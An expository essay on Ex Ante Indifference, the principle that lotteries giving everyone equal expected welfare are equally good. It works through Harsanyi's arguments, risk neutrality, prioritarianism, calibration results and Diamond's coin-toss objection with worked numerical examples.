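# Ex Ante Indifference: Should Lotteries with Equal Expected Values Count as Equally Good?

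## What Ex Ante Indifference says

According to Ex Ante Indifference, two options whose results depend on chance are equally good whenever each person has the same expected welfare under both. A person's expected welfare is the average of the welfare levels they might reach, weighted by their probabilities. *Ex ante* is Latin for "beforehand". Economists use it for judgments about people's chances before the uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post* for judgments about the results afterwards.

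Welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks social arrangements by how well off people are in them, long had little to do with chance. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that its classical theorems assume that traders know exactly what they are trading. In two papers from 1953 and 1955, the economist John Harsanyi took the theory of rational choice between gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed and applied it to society as a whole. Ex Ante Indifference derives from the 1955 paper. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, adopt it as an axiom and describe it as standard in welfare economics but very strong.

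### A lottery for two people

Suppose a decision affects only Ann and Bob, and a number measures how well off each of them ends up. An *outcome* is one complete way things may turn out, written as a list of numbers. For example, (8, 2) is the outcome in which Ann has welfare 8 and Bob has welfare 2. Each place in the list is an *attribute*. When the attributes are people's welfare levels, as here, an outcome is also a *distribution*. Attributes can also be other quantities. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) mention amounts of different commodities and, in medicine, quality of life and years of life, so that (0.8, 10) might mean ten years at four-fifths of full health.

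A *lottery* assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. A person's *individual prospect* is the chances the lottery gives that person, ignoring everyone else. Here are three lotteries for Ann and Bob.

| Lottery | Possible outcomes (Ann, Bob) | Ann's prospect | Bob's prospect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | (8, 2) or (4, 6), even chances | 8 or 4, even chances | 2 or 6, even chances |
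| K | (8, 6) or (4, 2), even chances | 8 or 4, even chances | 2 or 6, even chances |
| G | (12, 4) with chance ¼, (4, 4) with chance ¾ | 12 with chance ¼, 4 with chance ¾ | 4 for certain |

Under F, Ann's expected welfare is ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6, and Bob's is ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. Their expected welfare is the same under K. Under G, Ann's is ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 4 = 6, and Bob's is again 4.

In general, write F(w) for the probability that lottery F gives to outcome w, and w(x) for person x's welfare in that outcome. Then x's expected welfare under F is

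EV(F(x)) = the sum, over all outcomes w, of F(w) × w(x).

Ex Ante Indifference is the following conditional: if EV(F(x)) = EV(G(x)) for every person x, then F and G are equally good.

So F, K and G are equally good, and each is as good as their *expected distribution*, which is (6, 4) for certain. The principle implies nothing about how to rank two lotteries whose expectations differ, such as G and (7, 3) for certain.

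Everyone agrees on the probabilities here. Economists call this *risk*, as at a roulette table, and reserve *uncertainty* for situations like a horse race, where people bet on their own estimates. The distinction matters because, as Mongin and Pivato explain, a society can combine ex ante and ex post standards under risk but not, in general, under uncertainty.

### How lotteries compare

All the comparisons use one relation, "at least as good as". Two options are *equally good* if each is at least as good as the other; this is the "indifference" in the principle's name. They are *incomparable* if neither is at least as good as the other. For example, someone who adds up welfare gets 10 for both (8, 2) and (4, 6), and so counts these outcomes as equally good. Someone who thinks there is no exchange rate between Ann's welfare and Bob's counts them as incomparable.

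If Ann's 8 is raised to 9, then for the person who adds, (9, 2) is better than (4, 6), by 11 to 10. This follows because whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. For the person without an exchange rate, (9, 2) and (4, 6) may still be incomparable. Ex Ante Indifference implies that lotteries with equal expected values are equally good, not merely incomparable, so even a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other.

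*Independence* is the condition that F is at least as good as G exactly when mixing F with any third lottery H is at least as good as mixing G with H in the same proportion. For example, if (6, 4) is at least as good as (5, 4), then an even chance of (6, 4) or (0, 0) is at least as good as an even chance of (5, 4) or (0, 0), and vice versa. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), several people, including Jacob Marschak and John Nash, arrived at the condition in the late 1940s. It is the central axiom of expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a utility and ranks lotteries by their average utility. It has had opponents since the economist Maurice Allais rejected it in 1953.

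There are also two dominance conditions. Under *statewise dominance*, a lottery is better than another if it turns out better in every possible state. For example, a lottery that yields 5 on heads and 9 on tails is better than one that yields 4 on heads and 8 on tails.

*Stochastic dominance* depends only on the chances of the outcomes, not on which state brings which outcome. F stochastically dominates G if, for every outcome, F is at least as likely as G to yield something at least that good, and it does so strictly if it is more likely for some outcome. Suppose the first lottery now yields 9 on heads and 5 on tails, while its rival still yields 4 on heads and 8 on tails. The first lottery is now worse by 3 on tails, so it no longer statewise dominates its rival. It still stochastically dominates its rival, because its chance of yielding at least 9 is ½ against 0, at least 8 is ½ against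 ½, and at least 5 is 1 against ½.

### Two claims inside the principle

Ex Ante Indifference bundles together two ideas that a person could accept separately.

Ex Ante Indifference implies that only individual prospects matter. If everybody has the same prospect under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good, however people's fortunes are correlated. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) call this *Anteriority* in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. For example, in both lotteries F and K, Ann has an even chance of 8 or 4, and Bob has an even chance of 2 or 6. In F, Bob does badly when Ann does well, while in K they do well or badly together. Anteriority implies that F and K are equally good.

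The other idea is *risk neutrality* about welfare: each prospect counts only through its average. Replacing Ann's even chance of 8 or 4 by a certain 6 makes a lottery neither better nor worse, provided her fortunes are not tied to Bob's. (The proviso keeps the two ideas apart, since when fortunes are tied, fixing Ann's welfare also destroys a correlation.)

Together, Anteriority and risk neutrality imply the whole principle. By Anteriority, F is as good as a lottery in which separate coins settle Ann's and Bob's welfare, so that (8, 2), (8, 6), (4, 2) and (4, 6) each have a chance of ¼. By risk neutrality, we can replace Ann's prospect with a certain 6, which leaves an even chance of (6, 2) or (6, 6). We can then replace Bob's prospect with a certain 4, which leaves (6, 4). G becomes (6, 4) in one step, because only Ann's welfare varies in it. F and G are therefore both as good as (6, 4),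 so they are equally good. The same procedure works for any finite number of people. With infinitely many people it would never finish, so risk neutrality has to allow all the replacements at once.

Neither idea implies the other. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by the expected sum of the square roots of people's welfare. This ranking satisfies Anteriority, because each person's contribution depends only on that person's chances. But it violates risk neutrality. An even chance of 16 or 4 has the same expected welfare as a certain 10, yet the first scores (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and the second about 3.16. Anteriority is compatible with any attitude to risk. The main theorem that McCarthy and colleagues prove with it starts from any ranking of individual prospects, even one that violates independence.

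The reverse case, risk neutrality without Anteriority, comes up most naturally when the attributes are goods.

### Health, wealth and other attributes

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) discusses the principle for outcomes with several dimensions, such as quantities of two kinds of fruit, or a job's location and style of work. He calls it *Expectationalism*, the claim that every lottery is exactly as good as the certain outcome made up of its expected values. It implies that an even chance of (0, 0) or (4, 4) is as good as (2, 2) for sure.

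Expectationalism and Ex Ante Indifference are equivalent as long as the expected values form a possible outcome. If two lotteries have the same expected values, Expectationalism implies that each is as good as the same certain outcome, so the lotteries are equally good. Conversely, a lottery has the same expected values as its expected outcome, so Ex Ante Indifference implies that the two are equally good. But if welfare comes only in whole numbers, for example, no certain outcome matches an even chance of 0 or 1, since no one can have a welfare of ½. Ex Ante Indifference still applies to pairs of such lotteries with equal expected values.

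Lederman notes that someone can value each dimension linearly, be neither risk-seeking nor risk-averse, and still reject Expectationalism. He explains this by saying that taking the expectation discards information about how the values were combined in the possible outcomes.

*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove 2013) gives an example of how this can happen. An agent has utility 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy, and 0 for being neither. In one lottery, each of the four combinations has a chance of ¼, so the expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. In another, the agent has an even chance of being both healthy and wealthy or neither, so the expected utility is 5/2. Both lotteries give a ½ chance of health and a ½ chance of wealth, but the agent prefers the second because wealth adds more utility when the agent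 is healthy.

With health h and wealth w running from 0 to 1, the formula 2h + w + 2hw reproduces all four utilities. It is linear in each attribute when the other is held fixed, so the agent is risk-neutral about health and about wealth. The term 2hw makes expected utility depend on the correlation between the two.

This agent violates a condition that decision theorists call *additive independence*. Bacchus and Grove define it as indifference between any two lotteries with the same probabilities for each attribute taken singly. It is therefore the counterpart of Anteriority for attributes in general. It is weaker than Ex Ante Indifference because it applies only when the individual prospects are equal, not whenever their averages are.

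The condition goes back to the 1960s. Fishburn defined independence between two attributes through indifference between 50–50 gambles in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions* (1965), and covered any number of attributes in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, which Bacchus and Grove draw on, covers the theory at length.

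The main result is that, under expected utility theory, additive independence holds exactly when utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute. In the proof for two attributes, additive independence makes an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0) as good as an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b), since both give the same chances of a and of b. So u(a, b) + u(0, 0) = u(a, 0) + u(0, b). If u(0, 0) is set to zero, the utility of the pair is the sum of the utilities of a alone and b alone.

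Those separate functions may still be curved, as the square roots were, but Ex Ante Indifference requires them to be linear. An even chance of any two outcomes must be as good as the point midway between them, and likewise for every other proportion. The only utilities that satisfy this have the form (constant × first attribute) + (constant × second attribute) and so on, plus a fixed number. When the attributes are people's welfare levels, this is already a weighted sum of welfare, and Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism depends on it.

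### When an expected value exists

So far every lottery has had finitely many possible outcomes. If welfare levels are real numbers, each person's expected welfare is then a sum of finitely many terms, so it exists and is finite. This holds even with infinitely many people, because we calculate each person's expected welfare separately. Goodman and Lederman consider an infinite population but admit only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so everyone has a well-defined expected welfare.

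An infinite lottery gives positive probability to infinitely many outcomes, and its expected value can be infinite or undefined. Suppose the possible welfare levels are 2, 4, 8 and so on, with chances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If every second level is negative instead (2, −4, 8, −16, …), the gains add up to plus infinity and the losses to minus infinity, so the lottery has no expected value. These problems arise only when welfare levels are unbounded. If welfare must lie between 0 and 100, every infinite lottery has a finite expected value.

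The principle's content depends on the range of possible outcomes and on how many of them a lottery may include. If someone's expected welfare is undefined, the condition "the same expected welfare for everyone" has no clear meaning, and a defender must either restrict the principle or extend it.

### The case for the principle

The simple argument for Ex Ante Indifference is that if everyone's expectations are the same under two lotteries, neither lottery can be better for anyone's sake. If Ann expects 6 and Bob expects 4 under both lotteries, anyone who calls one lottery better has to find a reason that isn't on Ann's or Bob's behalf.

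Behind the question is the view that social value consists in what is good for individuals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call it ethical individualism, and they quote Harsanyi's refusal to appeal to "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Harsanyi's own premise in 1955 was that if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. (He stated it in terms of preferences, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk restate it in terms of value.)

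That premise supports Anteriority directly. If Ann's chances are identical in F and K, then F and K are equally good for her on any theory of how to value chances, and the same goes for Bob. Economists call the premise Pareto indifference, and McCarthy and colleagues accordingly describe Anteriority as a very weak form of it. (The related Pareto principle concerns improvements: an outcome that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone is better overall.)

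The argument is less secure for risk neutrality. Ann might reasonably think that an even chance of 8 or 4 is better for her than a ¼ chance of 12 and otherwise 4, although both average 6. In that case F is better than G for her sake, which answers the question.

Whether she can think this depends on what the numbers measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method derives a person's utilities from the gambles they would accept. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's illustration, someone who is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut has a utility for strawberries halfway between the other two. On such a scale, prospects with equal average utility are equally good by construction, so Ann's complaint cannot arise. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that nothing shows that this scale measures well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark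 debate on utilitarianism*, replies that before the 1940s "well-being" probably did not refer to any one scale, so Harsanyi was free to choose one and the dispute is largely about words. The reply seems right about Harsanyi, but for someone who measures welfare in another way, for example by how pleasant each year of life is, risk neutrality is still a substantial claim that needs its own argument.

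One can also resist the argument even for Anteriority by denying that every reason must be a reason on some particular person's behalf. In K, Ann always ends up 2 ahead of Bob, while in F she may end up 6 ahead. Someone who minds gaps between people will prefer K, although neither Ann nor Bob has better chances in it. If they instead mind variation in the total, they may well prefer F, where the total is always 10, to K, where it is 14 or 6.

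## One person: fifty for sure, or a coin toss for a hundred

Suppose a decision affects only Ann. Under the first option, her welfare is 50 for certain. Under the second, it is 100 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Her expected welfare is 50 either way, so Ex Ante Indifference implies that the two options are equally good.

With one person there are no correlations between people's fortunes, so two lotteries that give Ann the same prospect are the same lottery. Anteriority is therefore trivially true, and the case tests only risk neutrality.

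Many people would take $50,000 over a coin toss for $100,000, but that preference alone isn't evidence against the principle, because the second $50,000 usually improves a life less than the first. The numbers here measure welfare, not money, so going from 50 to 100 improves Ann's life exactly as much as going from 0 to 50. The principle implies that, compared with a sure 50, an even chance of gaining 50 makes up for an even chance of losing 50.

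### What dominance and independence leave open

Neither option stochastically dominates the other. The sure thing gives Ann a better chance of reaching at least 50 (1 versus ½), but the toss gives her a better chance of reaching 100 (½ versus 0).

Independence does not require indifference between the two either. Suppose Ann ranks lotteries by the expected square root of her welfare, which satisfies independence. The sure 50 scores about 7.07 and the toss scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so she prefers the sure 50. She would accept as little as 25 for certain in place of the toss.

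This ranking satisfies independence. If a mixture yields F with chance p and a third lottery H otherwise, its expected square root is p × (F's expected square root) + (1 − p) × (H's expected square root). Replacing F with G changes only the first term, so the two mixtures rank as F and G do. The ranking also satisfies stochastic dominance. If F strictly dominates G, we can turn G into F by moving probability from lower welfare levels to higher ones, and every such move raises the expected square root.

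So Ann can satisfy both conditions and still reject what Ex Ante Indifference implies. Someone who ranks lotteries by the expected square of welfare also satisfies both, and prefers the toss (5,000) to the sure fifty (2,500). The two conditions together do not imply the principle.

The principle is at least compatible with dominance in cases like this one. We can plot, for each welfare level, the probability that Ann ends up above it. If her welfare cannot fall below 0, the area under this graph is her expected welfare, because an outcome with welfare x and probability p adds a strip of height p and length x. The graph for the toss has height ½ from 0 to 100, and the graph for the sure thing has height 1 from 0 to 50, so both areas are 50.

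If F strictly dominates G, then F's graph is never below G's and is above it somewhere. In a finite lottery the graph is flat between one possible welfare level and the next, so F's graph is higher along a whole stretch and the area under it is larger. F therefore has the higher expected value. So two finite lotteries with equal expected values never strictly dominate each other, and the principle never counts two finite lotteries as equally good when dominance ranks one above the other. (If welfare can be negative, the same argument works with the area measured from the lowest level that either lottery can yield.) The argument requires finite areas, which unbounded welfare does not guarantee.

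### What the numbers measure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which derives utilities from gambles, would assign different numbers. If Ann's worst possible life has utility 0 and her best has utility 100, the life with welfare 25 has utility 50, because the square-root ranking treats that life as exactly as good as the coin toss. Her utility for any life is then ten times the square root of its welfare.

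| Ann's welfare, measured independently of risk | Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 100 |

On the utility scale, Ann turns down an expected 50 for a certain 70.7, and the principle gives no reason to object. She makes the same choices as before, but the outcomes are now assigned different numbers.

Risk neutrality, then, holds by construction on the utility scale but is a substantive claim on any other. The philosopher John Broome calls it Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. His *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992) defines it as the claim that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expected good. Ex Ante Indifference implies the hypothesis if more welfare for certain is better than less. Under Ex Ante Indifference, each prospect is as good for Ann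 as its expected welfare for certain, so the prospect with the higher expectation is always better for her.

Sen and Weymark dispute this assumption in their objection to Harsanyi. Both columns of the table put Ann's lives in the same order, and cubing the numbers in either column would preserve that order. But only the utility scale also ranks her gambles correctly by their averages, and the objection, as Greaves sets it out, is that a measure of well-being need not do so.

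Harsanyi was not persuaded. If Sen agreed that policies should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, Harsanyi wrote, then refusing to call those utilities welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen held that his numbers for welfare came from introspection and did not need to match anything in people's choices. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a quantity means nothing without a procedure for measuring it, while Sen thought we can simply grasp how much better one life is than another. She finds neither view tenable as it stands. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it made the normative case for Harsanyi.

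Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, considers two ways of defending Bernoulli's hypothesis. One is essentially Greaves's reply, that amounts of welfare have no definite meaning until we define them in terms of utility. The other is that we have an idea of amounts of benefit, but a person's welfare depends partly on how likely they were to get the benefit. Someone could then be risk-averse about benefits but risk-neutral about welfare.

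Cibinel answers both rescues with an example. In it, you care only about how well off a certain person is, and you know that they are in pain. You could learn either that they are risk-averse and in less pain, or that they are risk-seeking and in more pain. Each rescue implies that in some cases you should be indifferent between the two. But surely you should hope for less pain, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

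Cibinel concedes that this does not refute the principle. The example is persuasive about pain, because most people think they can compare amounts of pain without considering gambles. It is less clear that the goodness of a whole life comes in amounts in the same way. A defender of the principle could accept the example and still doubt that "50" means anything definite for a life until we say which gambles are as good as that life.

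Suppose that welfare does have its own scale. Cibinel argues that, extremes aside, Ann may then reasonably be cautious, neutral or bold about her own welfare. Suppose also that she knows the odds, wants only her own good and has coherent preferences. If she prefers the sure 50, anyone who calls the options equally good is disregarding the considered preference of the only person affected. A defender of that verdict has to reply either that her caution is a mistake or that what is better for her can differ from what she reasonably prefers for herself, and both replies are hard to accept.

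McCarthy and colleagues also point out that if Sen and Weymark are right that welfare has its own scale, a utilitarian who wants to add up welfare has no obvious commitment to expected utility theory, let alone to risk neutrality.

### Prioritarianism under risk

The objection so far has rested on Ann's own caution, but prioritarians have a reason to reject the principle even if she is neutral about risk. They hold, in the philosopher Derek Parfit's words, that "we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off these people are" (quoted in Otsuka's *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*). A smaller benefit to someone badly off can therefore matter more than a larger one to someone well off.

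The usual formalisation of prioritarianism, as Broome presents it in *Modern utilitarianism*, differs from utilitarianism only in applying a function f to each person's well-being before adding. The utilitarian adds up g₁ + g₂ + g₃ and so on, while the prioritarian adds up f(g₁) + f(g₂) + f(g₃) and so on, where f rises more and more slowly, as the square root does. The square root now expresses how much Ann's welfare matters morally, whatever her own attitude to risk.

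This formula ranks outcomes, and prioritarians disagree about how to extend it to lotteries. *Ex post* prioritarians apply f to the welfare people end up with, then take the expected value. If f is the square root, the sure 50 scores 7.07 and the toss scores 5, so the sure thing is better. A certain 30 (which scores 5.48) also ranks above the toss, even though it gives Ann 20 less expected welfare and, if she is neutral, she would much rather have the toss. *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that ex post prioritarianism violates the *ex ante* Pareto principle, on which a lottery is better if it gives everyone a higher expected welfare.

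*Ex ante* prioritarians apply f to each person's expected welfare, so both options score √50 and are equally good. This view satisfies Ex Ante Indifference for any number of people, because it considers only each person's expected welfare. With two people, however, it prefers a fair toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100), which scores 2 × √50 ≈ 14.14, to (49, 49) for certain, which scores 2 × √49 = 14. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the result scores only √100 + √0 = 10, which is worse than 14 by the prioritarian's own standard. The view therefore violates statewise dominance, and so, as Adler and colleagues note, it cannot fit expected utility theory for society as a whole.

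Ex post sufficientarianism is a more radical relative of the ex post view. Its proponents give absolute priority to people who fall below some threshold, and consider gains above it only to break ties. If the threshold is 40, they prefer the sure 50 to the toss, because only the toss might leave Ann below 40. But they must also prefer a sure 40 to a lottery with a 99.9% chance of 100 and a 0.1% chance of 39.

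The best-known argument against prioritarianism in one-person cases comes from *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve 2009). A healthy young adult learns that she will soon develop one of two impairments, each equally likely. The slight one would make it difficult to walk more than two kilometres, and the very severe one would largely confine her to bed. She must choose a treatment before she knows which it will be. One treatment would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe, and the other would cure the slight one, but neither treatment would help with both. She is indifferent between them.

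For example, suppose the very severe impairment is worth 0, its treated version 20, the slight impairment 80 and full health 100. The first treatment gives her an even chance of 20 or 80, and the second an even chance of 0 or 100, so both average 50. An ex post prioritarian using square roots scores them 6.71 and 5, and so must recommend the first. But in the argument as Porter (2012) recounts it in *In Defence of the Priority View*, a morally motivated stranger choosing for her may reasonably share her indifference.

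Otsuka and Voorhoeve contrast this with a choice for a group in which half will be very severely impaired and half slightly. It seems right to help the worse off in that case, even though helping either half would bring the same benefit. They infer that priority to the worse off comes from weighing the competing claims of different people, whereas in the young adult's case she alone stands to gain or lose. Prioritarians miss this difference because they apply f in the same way to both cases.

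The argument gives Ex Ante Indifference only partial support. Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure utility by a person's idealised preferences between gambles, so the young adult is risk-neutral about utility by definition. Their case shows at most that a stranger should not be more cautious on her behalf than she is. If utility were measured independently of such preferences, she might be cautious, and the stranger should then presumably be cautious too. In the group case, they also reject the utilitarian weighing that Harsanyi based on a principle of this kind.

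Prioritarians can also reply that their theory ranks outcomes by moral value and leaves open what a stranger may reasonably choose. This answers the objection that the theory gives bad advice, but the theory still conflicts with Ex Ante Indifference, which is a claim about which lottery is better.

### Small risks and large ones

An argument first made about money challenges everyone who rejects risk neutrality by using a curve such as the square root. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that an expected utility maximiser who is moderately cautious about small sums must be absurdly cautious about large ones. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, prove similar results about welfare. They compare (w, w), in which two people each have w, with (w − l, w + g), where l is a small loss to one person and g a small gain to the other. A prioritarian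 prefers the equal distribution when f(w) + f(w) is greater than f(w − l) + f(w + g). Halving both sides gives the condition for preferring a certain w to an even chance of w − l or w + g, so the results also apply to Ann and her coin.

Suppose that at every level of welfare Ann would rather stay where she is than take an even chance of losing ½ or gaining 1. Suppose also that she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function f of her welfare, which never gets steeper as her welfare rises. Let d be f(100) − f(99.5), the value to her of the last half unit below 100.

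Since she refuses the gamble at 100, the unit from 100 to 101 is worth less than d. Since she refuses it at 101, the unit from 101 to 102 is worth less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101, which is worth at most half of the unit from 100 to 101. So the unit from 101 to 102 is worth less than d/2. By the same reasoning, the next unit is worth less than d/4, and so on. All the units above 100 are together worth less than d + d/2 + d/4 + … = 2d. But the unit from 99 to 100 is worth at least 2d, so Ann must refuse an even chance of losing 1 or gaining any amount.

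She might say that she is cautious only when she is not already very well off. Nebel and Stefánsson allow for this by assuming that she refuses the small gamble only at levels up to 100. The implications for someone who has 75 for certain are still startling:

| If, at every level up to 100, Ann refuses an even chance of gaining 1 or losing… | …then she must prefer a certain 75 to an even chance of 25 or… |
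| --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 155 |
| 0.95 | 912 |
| 0.9 | 26,859 |
| 0.75 | about 9.4 billion |
| 0.5 | about 7.6 × 10²² |

The results are also a problem for defenders of the principle, who explain people's caution about money by saying that extra money does less and less for a person. Suppose that, for this reason alone, someone would refuse an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $1,000 at every level of total wealth up to $100,000. Then they must prefer a certain $75,000 to an even chance of $67,000 or $17 trillion. No plausible account of what money does for people implies this, so defenders must explain some ordinary caution another way or call it a mistake.

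Nebel and Stefánsson think that if we should give up caution about small stakes, utilitarianism is the natural view to adopt. For risk, however, the results still allow considerable caution. Someone who ranks gambles by the expected square root of welfare is almost neutral about small stakes. At a welfare of 50, they accept an even chance of losing 0.99 or gaining 1. Yet they value the toss between 0 and 100 at only 25. The argument is therefore strong against people who refuse small gambles at favourable odds, but has little force against people who are cautious only when a lot is at stake.

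The size of a unit of welfare is arbitrary, so our intuitions about 0.9 units may be unreliable. Nebel and Stefánsson suggest thinking of a unit as a year of very happy life, and they also prove a version of their result in percentages. This version assumes that multiplying all welfare levels by the same positive number never changes a ranking, which many prioritarians accept. Under this assumption, if Ann refuses, at a single level, an even chance of becoming 0.5% worse off or 1% better off, she must refuse at every level an even chance of becoming 2% worse off or better off by any factor.

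Another way to avoid this problem is to give up independence. Following the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, Ann could give extra weight to the worse half of her prospects, for example two-thirds to the worse result of a coin toss and one-third to the better. She values a toss between 0 and 100 at 33⅓. She refuses to risk losing more than ½ to gain 1, but her caution does not increase with the stakes, because she will risk losing any amount L to gain more than 2L.

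Nebel and Stefánsson have a second theorem for theories with this structure. They state it for 10,000 people ranked from worst off to best off, but the arithmetic is the same for a lottery with 10,000 equally likely results. Suppose that for each pair of neighbouring places in the ranking, Ann would rather have both results at the same level than have one 0.9 lower and the other 1 higher. She must then prefer any certain level w to an even chance of w − 2 or w + 1.23 × 10²²⁹. But the assumption is easier to reject for one person than for a population. Equality between two people may matter a great deal, while Ann has little reason to even out two results that each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening.

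## Two people and one good: whether a coin toss is fairer

With two people, who gets the chances matters as well as how good the chances are. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a good that can't be divided. Whoever gets it will have welfare 1, and the other will have 0. We could give it to Ann, which yields (1, 0) for certain, or toss a fair coin, which yields (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails.

Harsanyi (1955) derived the claim that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities. With equal weights, the sum is 1 whether Ann gets the good, Bob gets it or a coin decides, so a utilitarian is indifferent between the three. In a comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) objected that the toss is better than simply giving Ann the good, because it gives Bob a chance.

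Many people agree that a coin toss is fairer. Stefánsson's *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances* (2023) describes a hospital with one kidney and two patients who will both die without it and are alike in every morally relevant respect. Stefánsson thinks it would be better to toss a coin than simply to give the kidney to one of them. This judgment fits a general view called *ex ante egalitarianism*, which holds that a lottery is better, other things being equal, if people's expected welfare is more equal. The toss gives Ann and Bob an expected welfare of ½ each.

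### Why independence rules out a preference for the coin

Ann and Bob are alike, so we assume that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good. We then mix each of them, half and half, with (1, 0). Mixing (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives the coin toss, and mixing (1, 0) with itself gives (1, 0) for certain. By independence, these two mixtures are equally good because the two outcomes are, so the coin toss and the gift to Ann are equally good.

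Informally, if the coin lands heads, Ann gets the good under either option. If it lands tails, Bob gets it instead of Ann, which is no improvement. So it is hard to see how the toss could be better.

Treating (1, 0) and (0, 1) as incomparable rather than equally good doesn't make the toss better than (1, 0). Under independence, the toss is better than (1, 0) only if (0, 1) is better than (1, 0), and Permutation Invariance rules that out. Permutation Invariance is the condition that rearranging who is who in the same way in two distributions does not change their ranking. If (0, 1) were better than (1, 0), then swapping Ann and Bob would make (1, 0) better than (0, 1) as well.

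### What Ex Ante Indifference adds

Ex Ante Indifference does not rank the toss against the gift to Ann, because their expected values differ. It does imply that the toss is as good as (½, ½) for certain. Together with independence, this implies that (1, 0) is as good as (½, ½), which rules out any concern for equality between Ann and Bob.

Without independence, the principle leaves a good deal of room. Consider the rule that ranks lotteries by the smaller of the two expected welfares:

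| Option | Ann's expected welfare | Bob's expected welfare | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The good goes to Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The good goes to Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| (½, ½) for certain | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| (0.1, 0.1) for certain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The score depends only on expected welfare, so two lotteries that give each person the same expected welfare tie. The rule therefore satisfies Ex Ante Indifference, yet it ranks the toss above the gift to Ann. It violates independence, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0, but mixing each of them half-and-half with (1, 0) gives lotteries that score 0 and ½ respectively.

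The rule is crude because it gives (1, 0) the same score as (0, 0), ignoring Ann's gain. Ex ante prioritarianism also satisfies Ex Ante Indifference but doesn't have this defect, and it favours the toss. If we add the square roots of the two people's expected values, the toss scores 1.41 and giving Ann the good outright scores 1.

Ex Ante Indifference alone does not rule out ex ante egalitarianism, since both of these rules are ex ante egalitarian and satisfy it. Goodman and Lederman write that Diamond's example illustrates directly how the principle rules it out, but the conflict in that example comes from Weak Independence, the axiom they state alongside it. Weak Independence is one half of independence. It says that if one outcome is at least as good as another, it remains so when we mix both with the same third outcome in the same proportion. Applying this axiom once in each direction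 to (1, 0) and (0, 1) makes the toss and the gift equally good, without using Ex Ante Indifference.

Their remark does hold for the axiom they go on to use, Quasi-Independence, which follows from the two together. It concerns averaging outcomes person by person, not mixing them with probabilities. Averaging (1, 0) with itself gives (1, 0), and averaging (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives (½, ½). So if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, Quasi-Independence makes (1, 0) as good as (½, ½). Ex Ante Indifference is needed only for the step from the toss to the even split.

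### The price of preferring the coin

The rule of the smaller expected welfare gives the toss a value of ½ and a certain (0.1, 0.1) a value of 0.1, so it ranks the toss higher. But the toss always ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the rule gives each of these 0. By the rule's own values, (0.1, 0.1) is better whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the ranking violates statewise dominance. Anyone who followed the rule would choose the toss and then, whichever way the coin landed, wish they had chosen (0.1, 0.1).

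A subtler rule has the same problem if it satisfies Ex Ante Indifference. Suppose the toss is better than (1, 0) and better than (0, 1). By Ex Ante Indifference, (½, ½) for certain is as good as the toss, so it is also better than each of these outcomes. Since the toss can only end in one of them, (½, ½) is better than the toss by statewise dominance, which contradicts Ex Ante Indifference. A defender of Ex Ante Indifference who thinks the toss is better than either outcome must therefore give up statewise dominance as well as independence.

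People who reject Ex Ante Indifference can prefer the coin toss to giving one person the good outright, but if they accept statewise dominance, they cannot sacrifice any welfare for the toss. Suppose again that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good. By Pareto, (1.01, 0.01) is better than (1, 0), so it is also better than (0, 1). Since it is better than either result of the toss, it is better than the toss by statewise dominance. The same argument works for any improvement, however small.

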